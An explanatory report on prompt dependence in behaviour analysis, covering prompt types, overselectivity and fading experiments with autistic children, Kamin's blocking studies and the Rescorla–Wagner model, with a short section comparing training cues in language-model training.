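# Prompt dependence: when added cues take control of trained behaviour

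## What prompts are and how dependence on them is recognised

Prompt dependence is a training failure in which a learner responds correctly only when the trainer gives extra help, even after teaching that should have made the help unnecessary. The term comes from applied behaviour analysis, which changes behaviour by arranging the events before and after it. Most of the research concerns autistic children and people with intellectual disabilities. AI systems can fail in a similar way when engineers train them with hints, one fixed format, or scoring methods that they can detect.

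Suppose a teacher wants a child to pick out the written word "cup". She lays down cards that read "cup", "cap" and "hat", says "cup", and points at the right card. The child touches it and gets a few seconds with a favourite toy. On other trials she asks for "cap" or "hat", and she shuffles the cards and points every time. The child makes no mistakes in fifty trials. When the teacher stops pointing, the child picks the right card about one time in three, no better than guessing, because the child has learned to follow her finger. *Teaching Autistic Children to Use Extra-Stimulus Prompts* (Schreibman, Charlop and Koegel, 1982) describes four real children who at first failed to move from following a pointing finger to doing the task itself.

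In behaviour analysis, reinforcement is the delivery of a consequence that makes the preceding response more likely in future. Here, the toy is that consequence. ABAI's *Receptive Language for Minimally Verbal Children* (2025), a guide from the field's international association, describes the same arrangement in everyday teaching, where the teacher reinforces the correct selection to make accurate responding more likely. *An Assessment of Digital Stimulus Prompts to Teach Conditional Discriminations to Children* (Niland, 2023) defines a discriminative stimulus as a stimulus correlated with reinforcement for a specific response. The "cup" task is a conditional discrimination because the spoken word determines which card selection is reinforced on a given trial. The child has to hear the word and look at the letters, which together make up the target stimulus, the feature of the task that should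 control the response once training is over.

Stimulus control is the degree to which a response depends on the presence or value of a particular stimulus. More than one stimulus can control the same response. Gomes-Ng, Elliffe and Cowie (2026), in *Divided stimulus control depends on global, but not local, reinforcement contingencies*, give the example of a pigeon that gets food for pecking at a vertical line on a red background and none for pecking at a horizontal line on green. The pecking may come to depend on the colour, the line's orientation, or both, and the bird can earn the same food in each case.

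A prompt is help that the trainer adds to produce a correct response, because nobody can reinforce a response that never happens. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions*, a review of autism treatments, describes prompting as inserting a cue between the discriminative stimulus and the behaviour, which creates an opportunity for reinforcement. The trainer means the cue to be temporary. As she weakens it step by step (fading) or holds it back for a few seconds (prompt delay), control should pass to the target stimulus. Behaviour analysts call this transfer of stimulus control, and it did not happen in the "cup" case.

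### Kinds of prompt

With the three cards on the table, the teacher could help in any of these ways:

- physical: she takes the child's hand and moves it to the card, or only nudges the elbow;
- gestural: she points at the card or looks at it;
- model: she touches the right card herself and lets the child copy her;
- verbal: she says "it's the one on the left";
- positional: she puts the right card closer to the child than the others;
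- pictorial: she holds up a picture of a cup, or a second copy of the card.

Teachers often rank prompts by how intrusive they are. *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools* sets out one common order, from least to most intrusive: visual, verbal, gestural and modelling prompts, then partial physical guidance, then full physical guidance.

Niland sorts prompts into response prompts, which guide, instruct or model the response without changing the materials, and stimulus prompts, which change the materials or add something to them. The distinction is not always clear. Niland counts a pointing finger as a stimulus prompt but elsewhere in the same dissertation lists a therapist's gestures among the response prompts.

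A second division, which applies only to stimulus prompts, matters more for dependence. An extra-stimulus prompt is a cue placed alongside the target stimulus, such as a pointing finger, an arrow or a coloured border. A within-stimulus prompt exaggerates a feature of the target stimulus itself. To teach "cup" against "cap", the teacher could print the "u" and the "a" very large and shrink them to normal size over many trials. A child who responds to the large "u" is already looking at the letter that distinguishes the words, while one who responds to the finger is looking at a cue that will be removed. Schreibman (1975), in *Effects of within-stimulus and extra-stimulus prompting on discrimination learning in autistic children*, described the difficulty with an added cue as the need to respond to both the prompt and the training stimulus.

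Authors differ on where to draw the line between extra-stimulus and within-stimulus prompts. Niland played 50 children's apps and games for ten minutes each and counted 204 stimulus prompts, 115 of them extra-stimulus and 89 within-stimulus. A treasure chest with an arrow over it counted as extra-stimulus, while a treasure chest that wiggled counted as within-stimulus because the motion belonged to the chest. On a stricter usage, a within-stimulus prompt would have to exaggerate the feature that matters for the discrimination. Wiggling a card does not help distinguish "cup" from "cap", so it would be closer to an extra-stimulus prompt such as a pointing finger. Niland also reports a 1979 objection to both usages from Etzel and LeBlanc, who argued that the experimenter cannot decide which features will control the learner's final performance and can only find out.

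### Why a perfect score proves little

A child who read the cards would have got all fifty of the earlier trials right, but so would a child who followed the finger and never looked at a letter. As long as the finger always points to the right card, the two children behave identically, and more trials of the same kind would not tell them apart. The problem is even clearer with eliminative prompting, one of the techniques that *Exploring the Potential of Matching-to-Sample-Based Training Protocols to Enhance Language Abilities* lists. The teacher takes the wrong cards away, so the child can only pick the one left.

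To find out what controls the response, the trainer needs a probe, which is a test trial without the prompt. Everything else should stay the same, because a child who fails with a new teacher in a new room may be reacting to the teacher or the room rather than to the missing prompt. In *Emergent Intraverbal and Reverse Intraverbal Behavior Following Listener Training in Children*, the experimenters asked "When does Santa come?" while showing a picture that stood for Christmas, and their probe was the same question without the picture. Trainers can also probe during training. Niland describes a 1978 experiment on letters in which Wolfe and Cuvo probed each time a learner met the criterion at one step of fading, which let them tell when the letters began to control the response.

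Results from only a few probe trials are easy to misread. With three cards and nine trials, a child who guesses will get three right on average, but will get four or more right in about 35% of sessions and six or more in about 4%. Four out of nine is therefore almost no evidence that the child is doing more than guessing, while six out of nine is decent evidence.

A score of 67% is not yet evidence of reading, because children can reach it in different ways. A child who recognises "hat" but cannot tell "cup" from "cap" gets every "hat" trial right and half of the others, which averages (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 67%. A child who can read all three words but looks at the cards on only half the trials, and guesses on the rest, scores ½ + ½ × ⅓, which is also 67%. The two children need different teaching. A theoretical analysis (abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club) argues more generally that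 accuracy, especially at intermediate levels, can mislead experimenters about whether the relations they specified are the ones controlling responses.

The remedy is to test the parts separately. Gomes-Ng and colleagues showed pigeons a light that had both a colour and a speed of flashing, then tested only one of the two on each trial. A teacher can do much the same by tallying errors word by word. If all the mistakes are between "cup" and "cap", the child may be going by the first letter alone. Behaviour analysts call this stimulus overselectivity, which is control by only some of the relevant elements. *Stimulus control topography coherence theory* (McIlvane and Dube, 2003) defines coherence as the agreement between the properties a teacher specifies as relevant and the properties that come to control the learner's behaviour. It treats this agreement as a matter of degree, which can be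 measured with probes.

### Three failures under one name

A failed probe shows that the learner did not respond correctly without help, but not why. People use "prompt dependence" for at least three different situations. Niland's three participants, autistic children called Miles, Silas and June in the dissertation, illustrate these situations fairly well, though Niland does not classify the children this way. Each child heard a word from a tablet and had to touch the matching picture out of three. The prompt was either an animated pointing hand or a movement of the matching picture itself.

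In the situation closest to the "cup" case, the target stimulus never gained control. Miles often touched the screen before the recorded word had finished playing. After an error, the tablet repeated the trial with the pictures in the same places, so he could succeed by touching where the prompt had just been. Niland suspected he was doing this. When Niland changed the repeat trials so that the correct picture always moved, Miles went on to master the task.

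Silas showed a different pattern. He waited through the response interval until the prompt came, but on many trials he held a finger over the correct picture or stared at it from close up while he waited. He did not wait in a comparison condition that had never included prompts. Niland then gave him toys for correct unprompted answers and only praise for prompted ones, and Silas reached mastery. It seems he could already do much of the task and was waiting for help that had always arrived. The same learner can also show more than one pattern, as Miles did when he went through a period of waiting too.

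June never learned the task. By the last phase, her unprompted accuracy was at or below 44% with the pointing hand and varied between 11% and 66% with the moving picture. Her accuracy after a prompt was also erratic. Niland stopped after more than 25 hours of assessment. Strictly speaking, June could not have been dependent on these prompts, because they did not reliably work for her. In other cases, the prompt works but hides the missing skill. For example, full physical guidance puts a child's hand on the right card even if the child cannot see a difference between the words.

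Simple checks help to tell the three apart. If the trainer stops prompting, waits longer or rewards unaided answers more, a child who was only waiting should start to answer correctly. If she points at a wrong card, a child under the control of the finger will choose that card. A child who can read and trusts the trainer might do the same, so this check is not conclusive. If the child cannot match a printed "cup" to an identical printed "cup", the child has a more basic problem than prompt dependence.

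### Definitions in print

Published definitions of prompt dependence cover different members of this group. Missouri State University's *Avoiding Prompt Dependence*, a fact sheet for teachers, defines a prompt-dependent student as one who needs a prompt for a task already mastered. This definition includes Silas but excludes the child with the "cup" card, who had not mastered the task. Madden (2013), in *Evaluation of teaching errors related to prompt dependence*, instead defines prompt dependence as a failure to transfer stimulus control from the prompt to the discriminative stimulus. Under that definition, the "cup" child is the standard case.

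Definitions of prompt dependence differ, even between sources that cite the same paper. Gorgan (2017), in *Assessing Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children with Developmental Disabilities*, reports that Oppenheimer and colleagues (1993) defined it as a consistent failure to respond before the prompt despite having learned the skill. Niland, citing the same paper, mentions waiting for the prompt but not that the skill has been learned. Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024), in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, require only that correct responding consistently come after a prompt. Their example is a person who flips the light switch because a therapist says "Turn on the light", when the dark room should have been enough.

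The choice affects whether the learner or the teaching gets blamed. Madden complains that teachers explain a boy's failure to dress himself by saying that he is prompt dependent, which treats the name of the problem as its cause. Madden thinks faulty teaching is the more likely cause. That seems right as a default, although Madden's own experiment only partly supported it. Two participants mastered nothing under deliberately flawed teaching, but a third mastered the skills in every condition.

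For research purposes, Gorgan used a numerical test. A task counted as prompt dependent if the child needed a prompt on at least 80% of presentations, responded correctly unaided on no more than 20%, and responded correctly after a prompt on at least 80%. The last condition usefully screens out learners like June, but the test still cannot distinguish a learner who is waiting for a prompt from one who does not know the response. Ralph, a 16-year-old, met the criteria on household chores and then mastered one of them within four sessions once the prompts stopped, so he probably knew most of it beforehand. Three younger participants met the same criteria on two-word descriptions such as "frog jumping", for which the prompt was the experimenter saying the answer for them to repeat. They could name the animal and the action separately but had never put them together, so there is much less reason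 to think that they already had the skill.

### Language models in training and in use

The AI systems compared later in this report are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). Any regularity that improves the prediction is useful for this, even one that a person would think irrelevant.

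Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective collection, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model or a person. If the grader gives the same score to an answer copied from a hint and one worked out from the problem, training reinforces both equally, just as the child got the toy either by reading the card or by following the finger.

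When a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed but its surroundings change. Users phrase requests in their own way, nobody supplies hints, there may be no grader, and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and message format) may be new. A training cue is anything present in training that could control the model's behaviour and may be absent in use. AI engineers call any text given to a model a "prompt". This report uses "input text" or "instructions" for that, and keeps "prompt" for its older meaning of added help.

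The parallel between children and models has limits. A child experiences receiving a toy as a reward, whereas a grader's score is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model's parameters, and it need never appear in the model's input. Prompt dependence is also easier to test in models, because developers can hold the parameters fixed and run the same question a thousand times with the cue and a thousand times without it. A child may learn something from every trial, so testing can alter the result.

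## Experiments on pointing, colour and other added cues

A teacher who points at a word on a card gives the child two cues, the finger and the word. In the early 1970s, researchers around the psychologist Ivar Lovaas suspected that many autistic children, when given several cues at once, learn about only one of them. If so, pointing is a risky way to teach these children, because they may learn about the finger instead of the word.

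### A light, a noise and a cuff

*Processes and Mechanisms of Stimulus Over-Selectivity* (Reynolds, 2011) describes the first experiment, by Lovaas, Schreibman, Koegel and Rehm (1971), which did not involve teaching aids. The experimenters switched on a red floodlight, white noise and a pressure cuff around the child's leg together for five seconds at a time. Autistic, developmentally delayed and typically developing children had to press a lever when the cues came on and leave it alone when they were off. Once the children could do this, the experimenters presented each cue separately to see which ones still produced a press.

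The typically developing children responded about equally to each cue. The autistic children responded to one cue more than to the others, and the developmentally delayed children fell in between. The experimenters then took a cue that a child had ignored and trained it on its own, and the child learned to press the lever in response to it. So the child could hear the noise or feel the cuff, but had learned little about it during the original training.

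Lovaas and Schreibman (1971) repeated the experiment with only a sight and a sound, instead of cues to three senses. They still found overselectivity, although it was milder, and the children did not consistently favour one sense. Koegel and Wilhelm (1973) used only visual cues. They showed each child two cards with two pictures on each, rewarded pointing to one of the cards, and afterwards tested the pictures singly. One picture controlled the choices of 12 of the 15 autistic children, whereas the typically developing children chose both of the correct card's pictures every time. Experiments with pairs of sounds, such as a high tone with clicks, gave similar results.

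A cue that gains control in this way can be trivial. Schreibman and Lovaas (1973) taught children to tell a clothed male doll from a clothed female one, then swapped the heads and changed or removed the clothes. Typically developing children relied mainly on the heads but could use the clothing too. The autistic children relied on one minor detail, such as the shoes, and could not tell the dolls apart without it.

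Allen and Fuqua (1985) objected that some early studies tested for overselectivity by making the child choose between items that were all wrong, such as part of the incorrect card and something new. This choice reveals little about what the child had learned of the correct card. Reynolds examined a related concern in adults who were also doing a demanding second task. The adults were overselective whether the alternative at the test was a picture from the incorrect card, a neutral picture or a new one. This result does not resolve the problem with the early studies of children, but it makes the effect less likely to be a product of one kind of test.

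### Pointing against an exaggerated feature

Overselectivity suggests that a child who learns about one cue at a time should have trouble with a pointing finger, because the finger and the card compete, and less trouble when the prompt is part of the card. Schreibman (1975) tested this with six autistic children on two tasks, which Niland describes.

In the visual task, the child saw two cards with printed images and had to point to the correct one, which was the same image on every trial. For the extra-stimulus prompt, the experimenter pointed at the correct card and moved the finger farther away in steps. Each session began with a measurement of that distance to keep the finger's position consistent. For the within-stimulus prompt, the experimenter used five versions of the cards to enlarge and intensify the correct image and then return it to normal.

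The auditory task followed the same design. The child had to press a bar on hearing one of two sounds. The added cue was a buzzer that went off with the correct sound, while the exaggerated version was the correct sound played louder. The children first needed training to follow the finger and the buzzer.

Niland counts the children who learned under each prompt as follows:

| Task | Exaggerated feature | Added cue |
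|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two images | 5 of 6 (size and intensity) | 3 of 6 (pointing finger) |
| Pressing a bar for one of two sounds | 6 of 6 (volume) | 4 of 6 (buzzer) |

These counts are more favourable to the added cues than Schreibman's own abstract, so the right-hand column is uncertain. If Niland's counts are right, the totals are weak evidence. If the two prompts were equally good and the eight successes in the visual task fell at random across twelve attempts, the exaggerated feature would get five or more of them about 27% of the time. Adding the auditory task lowers the corresponding figure to about 8%, but the same six children appear in both rows, so even that overstates the amount of independent evidence.

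The results after a failure are more persuasive, because each child serves as his or her own comparison. When the added cue did not work, Schreibman switched the child to the exaggerated feature, and according to Niland, the child then learned in four cases out of five. But the exaggerated feature always came second in these cases. The child had already spent many trials looking at the same cards or listening to the same sounds, and some of that practice may have helped.

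Because of the training beforehand, the finger and the buzzer had already led to rewards when the main task began, while the image or sound they accompanied had not. An established cue can prevent learning about a new one that appears alongside it, an effect called blocking, even in learners who are not overselective. A failure to transfer from the finger therefore does not prove overselectivity. The prior training does not make the experiment unrealistic, since a teacher would normally choose a prompt that the child already follows.

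Wolfe and Cuvo (1978) ran a larger test with 24 people with intellectual disabilities who were learning to tell letters apart. One prompt was to make the distinguishing parts of the letters bold and gradually reduce the intensity; the other was to point and gradually move the finger away. The bold features worked for more people, and those who learned with both prompts needed fewer trials with the bold features. The disadvantage of pointing therefore extends beyond autistic children and beyond Schreibman's sample of six.

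In 1982, Schreibman and colleagues tested more directly whether overselectivity makes pointing prompts fail, by reducing it and seeing whether pointing then worked. Their participants were the four children mentioned earlier, who had failed to learn a complex visual discrimination both by trial and error and with a pointing prompt that was gradually faded. After the experimenters taught them to respond to two cues together, the children could use the pointing prompt. Four children is a very small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the children had been unable to see the difference between the cards.

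### Colour as a prompt

Colour is a natural prompt because children notice it easily and a teacher can fade it smoothly. In 1976 two researchers in California tested whether it helped. They taught a group of autistic children and a group of typically developing children to tell two colours apart, then added those colours to new pairs of stimuli and faded them out to try to teach four new discriminations. A second group of typically developing children had to learn the same four discriminations by trial and error, without the added colours.

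The typically developing children learned more discriminations without the colour prompts than with them. With the prompts, the autistic children failed to transfer more often than the typically developing children did, and they generally kept responding to the colour as it faded. When the researchers removed the prompts altogether, children in both groups who had failed with them learned the discriminations.

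The comparison with trial and error is fair for the typically developing children, since one group had the prompt and the other did not. There was no unprompted group of autistic children. The evidence that colour harmed them comes from their later success without it, which followed a lot of practice with the same stimuli. One could also object that these discriminations were evidently easy enough to learn by trial and error. Schreibman's four children in 1982 could not learn their task that way, and a teacher has better reason to add a cue when a pupil is making no progress without one.

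Still, this experiment is the clearest reason not to treat prompt dependence as peculiar to autism, because an added cue hindered children with no diagnosis. Teachers commonly give more help to children with more severe difficulties, and the researchers concluded that they may be giving the most help to the children it harms most.

### Which feature, and on which card

Even if exaggerating part of the card is better than adding something to it, the teacher still has to decide what to exaggerate. Enlarging the "p" would not help a child tell "cup" from "cap", as enlarging the "u" does, because both words end in "p". Printing the whole correct word larger is an in-between case, because the child has to look at the right card but can pick it out by size without comparing the letters. Some behaviour analysts therefore prefer the term "criterion-related prompt" for one that exaggerates a feature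 that should control the response at the end of training. As Niland points out, authors sometimes use this term interchangeably with "within-stimulus prompt", which hides the difference between enlarging the "u" and enlarging the whole word.

The teacher can also choose which of the two cards to return to normal first. In *S+ versus S− Fading in Prompting Procedures with Autistic Children*, Schreibman and Charlop (1981) taught eight autistic children two discriminations each. For one they changed the correct card first while the incorrect card stayed constant, and for the other they did the reverse. Seven of the eight learned significantly faster, and with fewer errors, when the correct card changed first.

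Schreibman and Charlop relate this to research on novelty. A child may be drawn to whichever card looks different from last time, which helps if that card is the correct one. If so, a child could also score well for a while just by choosing the card that had changed, which would be another cue that disappears when the fading ends. The children did learn the discriminations in the end, so they cannot have been relying on novelty alone. The design also improves on Schreibman's in 1975 because every child learned under both procedures, with different material for each, so the comparison did not depend on one procedure succeeding where the other had failed.

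### Later comparisons

Cengher and colleagues (2018) reviewed six studies that compared the two kinds of stimulus prompt, including those of Schreibman and of Wolfe and Cuvo. According to Niland, they concluded that within-stimulus prompts worked for more participants, and three of the six studies had found extra-stimulus prompts ineffective. Six small studies with similar results are stronger evidence than one, but they do not all compare the same things. Rincover, Summers and Feldman (1994), in *Comparison of extra- and within-stimulus prompting to teach prepositional discriminations*, worked with five preschoolers who had difficulty telling "in" from "on". Their extra-stimulus prompts included modelling, gestures, positioning and sounds. Many behaviour analysts would call modelling a response prompt, and it probably directs a child's attention differently from a sound.

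In 2023, Niland found no comparative evaluation of stimulus prompts in nearly 30 years and suspected that the labour had discouraged researchers. They have to make several versions of every card for every skill, or measure the distance of a pointing finger. The newer studies use tablets, which remove much of that work, but their results are less clear-cut than those of the older studies.

Chebli and colleagues (2019) made the correct picture grow on the screen for seven autistic children, but managed to remove this prompt for only three of them. Yorlets and colleagues (2018) began teaching a child with a glowing coloured box around the correct picture, but had to replace it with bolder outlines before the child learned. They did not formally compare the two cues, so the child might have learned with the box in time. Fisher and colleagues (2007) found that added cues can work. Two autistic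 children learned when a therapist combined two cues, holding up a copy of the correct picture and pointing, but did not learn when the therapist used model prompts instead.

Niland's own experiment, with Miles, Silas and June, is the most direct recent comparison. Two of the three children learned with both the pointing hand and the moving picture, and took about the same time with each. The moving picture, like the wiggling card, exaggerated no distinguishing feature. On the stricter usage, both cues were therefore irrelevant to the task, and similar results are about what one would expect, despite the apparent conflict with the 1970s results.

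Miles and Silas also needed the changes to rewards and error correction described earlier. Niland (2021) had already said, in a report to the study's funder, that the finding depended on such changes. Behaviorist Book Club lists a 2026 version of the study in the journal *Behavioral Interventions*, with the same qualification.

Almost all of these experiments used a choice between two or three items. This makes the right answer easy to specify and errors easy to count, but it also means that the added cue alone is enough to solve the task. Dressing or doing the laundry involves a sequence of steps, and a single arrow cannot guide someone through all of them, so the ranking of prompts found in these experiments may not carry over to such tasks.

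### Autism or developmental level

Early researchers thought overselectivity was specific to autism because around 80% of the autistic children in their studies showed it, while most of the typically developing children did not. But many of the autistic children also had severe intellectual disabilities, so the comparison could not separate the effects of autism from those of intellectual disability.

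Later studies tried to separate the effects of autism from those of mental age. Bailey (1981) trained children on cards with three elements and found that autistic children tended to respond to one element, children with learning disabilities to two, and typically developing children to all three. Litrownik and colleagues (1978) found more overselectivity in children with Down's syndrome than in autistic children. Schover and Newsom (1976) found similar scores in autistic and typically developing children matched on mental age. In a study by Dickson, Deutsch and colleagues (2006) at residential special schools, 35 of the 49 people who passed the preliminary tests were overselective, and overselectivity was associated with mental age.

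These results fit the view that overselectivity depends on developmental level, but other results do not. Frankel and colleagues (1984) found more overselectivity in autistic children than in children with learning disabilities whose IQs were lower. *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism*, a review of attention in autism, accepts the link with intellectual level but cites studies that found greater overselectivity in autistic people even after controlling for mental age.

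A difference that remains after matching children on mental age could come from autism, but it could also come from differences in experience or in particular skills. A six-year-old with an IQ of 33 has a mental age of about two years (72 months × 0.33 ≈ 24 months), so the match would be a typically developing toddler. Reynolds cites Baumeister's (1967) objection that the two have had very different lives. The older child has four more years of experience, and may have spent much of it failing at tasks that adults set. Mental age is also an average over many subtests, so two children with the same mental age may be good at quite different things.

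Reed and Gibson (2005) and others found that typical adults also become overselective, relying on one element of a pair, when they have to do a second, demanding task at the same time. McHugh and Reed (2007) found the same in people aged 18 to 22, 47 to 55 and 70 to 80. This suggests that overselectivity depends partly on how much a task demands relative to what the learner can manage at that moment, and so is not a fixed trait. It would explain why three cues produced a stronger effect than two.

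Yet autistic traits seem to matter somewhat even among adults. Reed (2017), in *Over-Selectivity is Related to Autism Quotient and Empathizing, But not to Systematizing*, trained 80 people aged 18 to 60 to choose one pair of elements over another and then tested, without feedback, what they had learned about each element of the correct pair. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits were more overselective, as were those who scored lower on empathy. Low mental age is unlikely to explain these results, but a correlation with questionnaire scores does not show that autism causes narrow learning.

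The best modern estimate of stimulus overselectivity in autistic children comes from Rieth, Stahmer and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the prevalence of stimulus overselectivity in children with ASD* (autism spectrum disorder). They tested 42 children aged 3 to 10, nearly all from public schools and preschools, who understood language at least as well as a typical three-year-old. The experimenter put down a green cube and an orange pyramid and asked for "the correct block", without mentioning colour or shape. To pass this stage, a child had to get at least 80% correct in each of two sets of ten trials. By then the experimenter was rewarding only about one correct answer in three with toys or snacks, so that unrewarded test trials would not stand out.

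The test mixed in two new pairs. A green T and an orange T differed only in colour, and a pink cube and a pink pyramid differed only in shape. Each pair appeared ten times. Rieth and colleagues called a child overselective if the child still chose correctly between the original blocks but scored at least 80% on one feature and between 25% and 75% on the other.

Eight of the 42 children (19%) met this definition, four relying on colour and four on shape. Excluding the six who never mastered the original pair or lost it during the test raises the figure to 22%. With so few children, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%, but even 33% is far below 80%.

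The early researchers may still have been right about the children they tested, despite the drop. Those children were severely affected, many probably faced life in an institution, and some may have functioned below the level of a three-year-old. *Stimulus Overselectivity in Typical Development* (2013) gave a similar colour-and-shape task to 37 typically developing preschoolers to find the age at which children can manage it. Rieth and colleagues report that typically developing children are regularly overselective until about three, which is why they set a minimum language level. That minimum must account for part of the fall from 80%. They also mention broader diagnostic criteria, earlier and better teaching, and their use of about the easiest task possible, with two features and familiar blocks. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

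Within the sample, though, developmental level explained little of the overselectivity. The eight overselective children had an average language age of 4.4 years, slightly above the 4.1 years of the 22 children who passed both feature tests. Only four children were noticeably more advanced. They explained their choices aloud ("It's the green cube"), and none of them was overselective. In an informal comparison, 19% of the autistic children were overselective, against 6% of typically developing children on a similar test. Together with Frankel's results, these findings make it likely that developmental level explains most of the very high early figures and that autism has a smaller effect of its own.

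Rieth and colleagues suggest that teachers could use the block test to decide which children need special training with multiple cues. Ten trials per feature are rather few for that purpose. A child who has learned only the colour will guess on the shape trials, and about 5% of the time will get eight or more right and seem to know both features. The opposite mistake may be more common. A child who knows both features but slips on 15% of trials will fail exactly one of the two feature tests about 29% of the time, and so may look overselective. If the child slips on only 5% of trials, the chance falls to about 2%. Before changing how a child is taught, a teacher should repeat the test of the feature the child failed, preferably on another day.

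## How an added cue takes control

Blocking by an established cue may explain some of the failures when Schreibman used a pointing finger as a prompt in 1975. In a related effect called overshadowing, the learner has no earlier training with either cue, but the more conspicuous one still reduces learning about the other. A pointing finger could block learning about a letter because most children have followed fingers since infancy, and could overshadow the letter because it stands out more.

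### Kamin's rats

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, demonstrated blocking in the 1960s with rats that had learned to press a bar for food. A few times a day, a light, a noise or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured fear by dividing the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

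After different kinds of training, each rat met the light on its own:

| Training, with a shock on every trial | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together (8 trials) | 0.05 |
| Noise alone (16), then light and noise together (8) | 0.45 |
| Noise alone (24) | 0.44 |
| Light and noise together (8), then noise alone (16) | 0.25 |

Eight trials in which a light and a noise together preceded a shock were enough to make rats fear the light. When sixteen trials with the noise alone came first, the same eight trials left rats reacting to the light much like rats that had never encountered it. The total number of shocks does not explain this, since rats that had the noise trials last did fear the light. Kamin attributes their weaker fear to the four days between their last trial with the light and the test. Swapping the light and noise gave the same result, and less training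 with the first signal produced only partial blocking.

Kamin could remove the block by repeatedly presenting the noise without a shock until the rats no longer feared it, but only if he did this before the trials with both signals, not after. If children are like these rats, a teacher who makes her pointing meaningless after the lessons will not find that they had learned to read the word all along.

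To study overshadowing, Kamin trained rats with light and noise together from the start. When the noise was loud (80 decibels), the rats came to fear both signals, with ratios of 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise. With a 50-decibel noise, the ratios were 0.03 and 0.42, so the rats had learned very little about the noise, although other rats learned to fear it when it was the only signal. Kamin suggested that overshadowing is blocking within a single course of training. In his account, rats learn about the strong signal first, and the shock no longer surprises them by the time they might learn about the weak one.

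### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for learning from surprise. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, conclude that few models in experimental psychology have had as much influence. For each cue present on a trial,

Δ*V* = *α* × *β* × (*λ* − Σ*V*)

- *V* is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly the learner expects the outcome because of that cue, and Δ*V* is the change in *V* on this trial.
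- *α* is the cue's salience, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more noticeable cue.
- *β* is a learning rate, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the outcome, such as a shock or a toy.
- *λ* is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support. It is zero if the outcome does not occur.
- Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Cues compete because they share one error. Once their strengths add up to *λ*, no cue can gain more strength, however little it has.

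Suppose a teacher always points at the right card. Let *β* and *λ* be 1, and let the salience be 0.4 for the finger and 0.1 for the printed word. Both cues start with no strength.

| Trial | Error at the start | Finger after the trial | Word after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

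The finger gains four times as much strength as the word on every trial, so it ends up with four fifths of the total, an effect called overshadowing. Trained alone, the word would have a strength of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after *n* trials, which passes 0.2 on the third trial and approaches 1. The teacher may still have reason to point, because this calculation assumes that the toy follows on every trial, and a child who guesses among three cards earns it only a third of the time.

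If the child has already learned to follow fingers, the finger starts with a strength of 1. The error on the first trial is then 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the word gains 0.1 × 0 = 0 on that trial and every later one, which is complete blocking. If the finger starts at 0.5, the initial error is 0.5 and the word eventually gains a fifth of that, ending at 0.1. This matches Kamin's partial blocking after shorter training.

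The rule fits overshadowing less well than these examples suggest. In the calculation, the word's strength stays near 0.2 however long training continues, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite an experiment in which overshadowing diminished with extended training. Overshadowing disappeared in Kamin's rats when he used a shock of 4 milliamperes instead of 1. A larger *β* cannot explain this, because it speeds up learning about both cues equally and leaves their shares the same. A larger *λ* might explain it if a small share of a very large total is enough to make a rat stop pressing.

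### Why fading can fail

According to the rule, fading works by lowering the learner's expectation below the actual outcome. In the simplest version, a cue is either present or absent. To represent a faded prompt, we can multiply both its contribution to the expectation and its salience by a visibility between 0 and 1. A finger with a strength of 1 and a visibility of 0.5 produces an expectation of only 0.5. The error is then 0.5, and the word gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in strength on the first such trial.

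If the teacher halves the visibility each time the error has gone, the strengths develop as follows:

| Visibility of the finger | Finger's strength at full visibility | Word's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| 1/8 | 1.91 | 0.76 |
| 1/16 | 1.94 | 0.88 |

By the last row, the word alone could produce most of the response. But the finger's strength as a cue has also nearly doubled, because the child has earned toys by responding to fainter and fainter versions of it.

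The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a finger half as visible makes the child expect the toy half as strongly. But a finger 30 centimetres from a card can identify it as clearly as one touching it. If the child can still tell which card the teacher means, the expectation stays at 1 and the error at zero, so the child learns nothing about the word. The child follows the finger until it vanishes and then has to guess.

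This rule may explain why the autistic children in the 1976 experiment kept following the fading colour, and why they later succeeded without it. Once the colour was gone, a correct guess brought an unexpected reward, and the remaining features could gain strength from it. Prompt delay creates a similar opportunity on each trial by presenting the target stimulus alone for a few seconds before the prompt.

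### Surprise or attention

Kamin's rats must have noticed the light, because adding it disturbed their reaction to the noise. This ruled out his first idea, that the noise took up their attention and kept them from noticing the light. In 153 rats that had already had sixteen noise trials, the median suppression ratio rose from 0.02 on the last of these trials to 0.15 when the light was first added, before the shock on that trial could have any effect. The ratio rose in 106 rats and fell in only 17.

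Perhaps the rats noticed the light once and then ignored it because it predicted nothing new. To check, Kamin gave previously blocked rats four more trials that paired the light alone with a shock. Rats that had already had eight trials with the light and noise together learned faster (median ratio 0.28) than rats that had never seen the light (0.38). But rats that had had only one such joint trial also scored 0.28. So the eight-trial rats had learned a little on the first joint trial and apparently nothing on the next seven.

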